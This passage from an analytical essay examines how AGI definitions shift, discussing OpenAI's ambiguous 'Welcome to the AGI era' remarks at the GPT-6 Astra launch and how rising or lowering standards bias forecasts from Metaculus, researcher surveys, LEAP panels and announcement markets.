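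The new terms also changed Microsoft's interests. The Decoder notes that Microsoft now profits mainly as a major shareholder in OpenAI. Microsoft used to benefit from a late declaration of AGI, but it may now benefit from an early one if a declaration raises the value of its shares.

### What OpenAI declared in September 2026

Just over four months later, OpenAI came closer to declaring AGI than it had before. When it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that Brockman once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but now thinks it has arrived in bits and pieces. He said it was reasonable to see Astra as the first AGI.

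It is unclear whether this was a declaration by the company. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) presents it as Brockman's personal belief, with users free to decide for themselves. The Next Web (2026) reports more bluntly that OpenAI's president says AGI has arrived. According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He didn't say yes or no, but he did confirm that the clause had ended.

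The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was even less committal in a podcast recorded before the briefing. According to the Australian magazine Information Age, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said a declaration would have no significance. He also said AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close.

OpenAI has two definitions of AGI that Brockman could have used. One is in its charter, and the other describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans this means, and smarter at what. Even the charter's definition can change when people repeat it. Forlini's article describes it as a system that can do *all* economically valuable work at least as well as people, which unintentionally raises the standard, because the charter says "most".

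AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who also credited Astra with AGI, had given a definition, a test or a threshold for evidence. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Without a stated standard, nobody can judge whether these scores are high enough to count as AGI.

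The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations within days of Brockman's remarks. An internal model stronger than Astra had found the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. Crediting one model with everything a company's models can do lowers the standard for AGI without changing its wording.

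Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI was valued at more than $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public. This gives it a motive to set a low standard for AGI, but doesn't show that Brockman was insincere, since Astra was much more capable than earlier models. The end of the clause may have mattered mainly by reducing the consequences of his remark. A year earlier, a similar statement could have started a formal process with billions of dollars at stake.

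### Which way the bias runs

A fixed checklist mostly prevents a rising standard from biasing forecasts. Metaculus's conditions don't get harder as people get used to chatbots, so this bias can enter only if users go by their own idea of AGI instead, which would make their dates too late. The bigger problem is that the checklist ages. A test from 2020 can become trivial, or it can delay the date for reasons that no longer have anything to do with intelligence, as the Atari game may have done. The date is then still a valid forecast of when the checklist will be met, but it becomes less and less useful as a forecast of AGI.

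**Surveys of researchers** also have fixed wording, but AI Impacts' definition of HLMI requires machines to beat "human workers" without specifying workers from which year. If people get better at their jobs by using AI, a respondent may imagine a standard that rises as AI improves. Respondents also seem to answer partly from a general idea of AGI. Both problems would make the forecast dates too late, by an unknown amount.

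LEAP's definition avoids the first problem by fixing human performance at its 2025 level. But a future panel will decide the question by vote, and its members will have to interpret the rest of the definition. Suppose accountants do 100 tasks and AI can do 90 of them better, which meets the 90% requirement for that occupation. If accountants then hand over 50 of those 90 tasks to AI, they are left with 50, of which AI can do only 40 better, or 80%. AI would qualify if panellists counted the tasks of 2025, but would fall short if they counted only the tasks that accountants still perform, even though it is no worse than before.

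If panellists do become stricter, the vote will come after AI has met today's standard. A forecaster who foresees this can be right about the vote, but readers who take her date as the arrival of AGI will expect it too late. The size of their error depends on how fast the standard rises, which is unknown. Suppose she expects the vote in 2050, 24 years from now. In the model, if the panel's standard rises a tenth as fast as AI improves, AI would meet today's standard in about 22 years, or 2048. If it rises half as fast, AI would get there in 12 years, or 2038. A forecaster who doesn't foresee any rise will expect the vote too early. LEAP's published medians don't show which kind of forecaster is more common.

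Announcement contracts are the most likely to give dates that are too early for AGI, because they pay out when a company claims to have AGI, and companies with shares to sell have a reason to make that claim under a low standard. The bias could occasionally go the other way, because a company can get the publicity without a formal declaration, as Brockman's answer shows. Traders on the OpenAI contract then have to guess whether his words count. The size of the bias depends on what a few executives decide to say, so a study of public attitudes would not reveal it.

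Some forecasts of AGI don't define it. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine forecasts from the October edition of an annual review of the field, and the full text of one is "AGI 2027." Most of the others describe an event that somebody could check, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents.

Since 2018, the report has graded 69 forecasts, with 33 hits, 23 misses and 13 partial hits. Even its more detailed forecasts can be difficult to grade. It predicted that AI agents would make a "meaningful scientific discovery" from start to finish, and marked this as partly right because people disagreed about how significant the discoveries were. The forecast "AGI 2027" is much less specific. AGI arrived before 2027 by Brockman's standard, but the forecast could easily fail by LEAP's. Next autumn's grade could therefore depend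 on which standard the graders choose, even if they get all the facts right.
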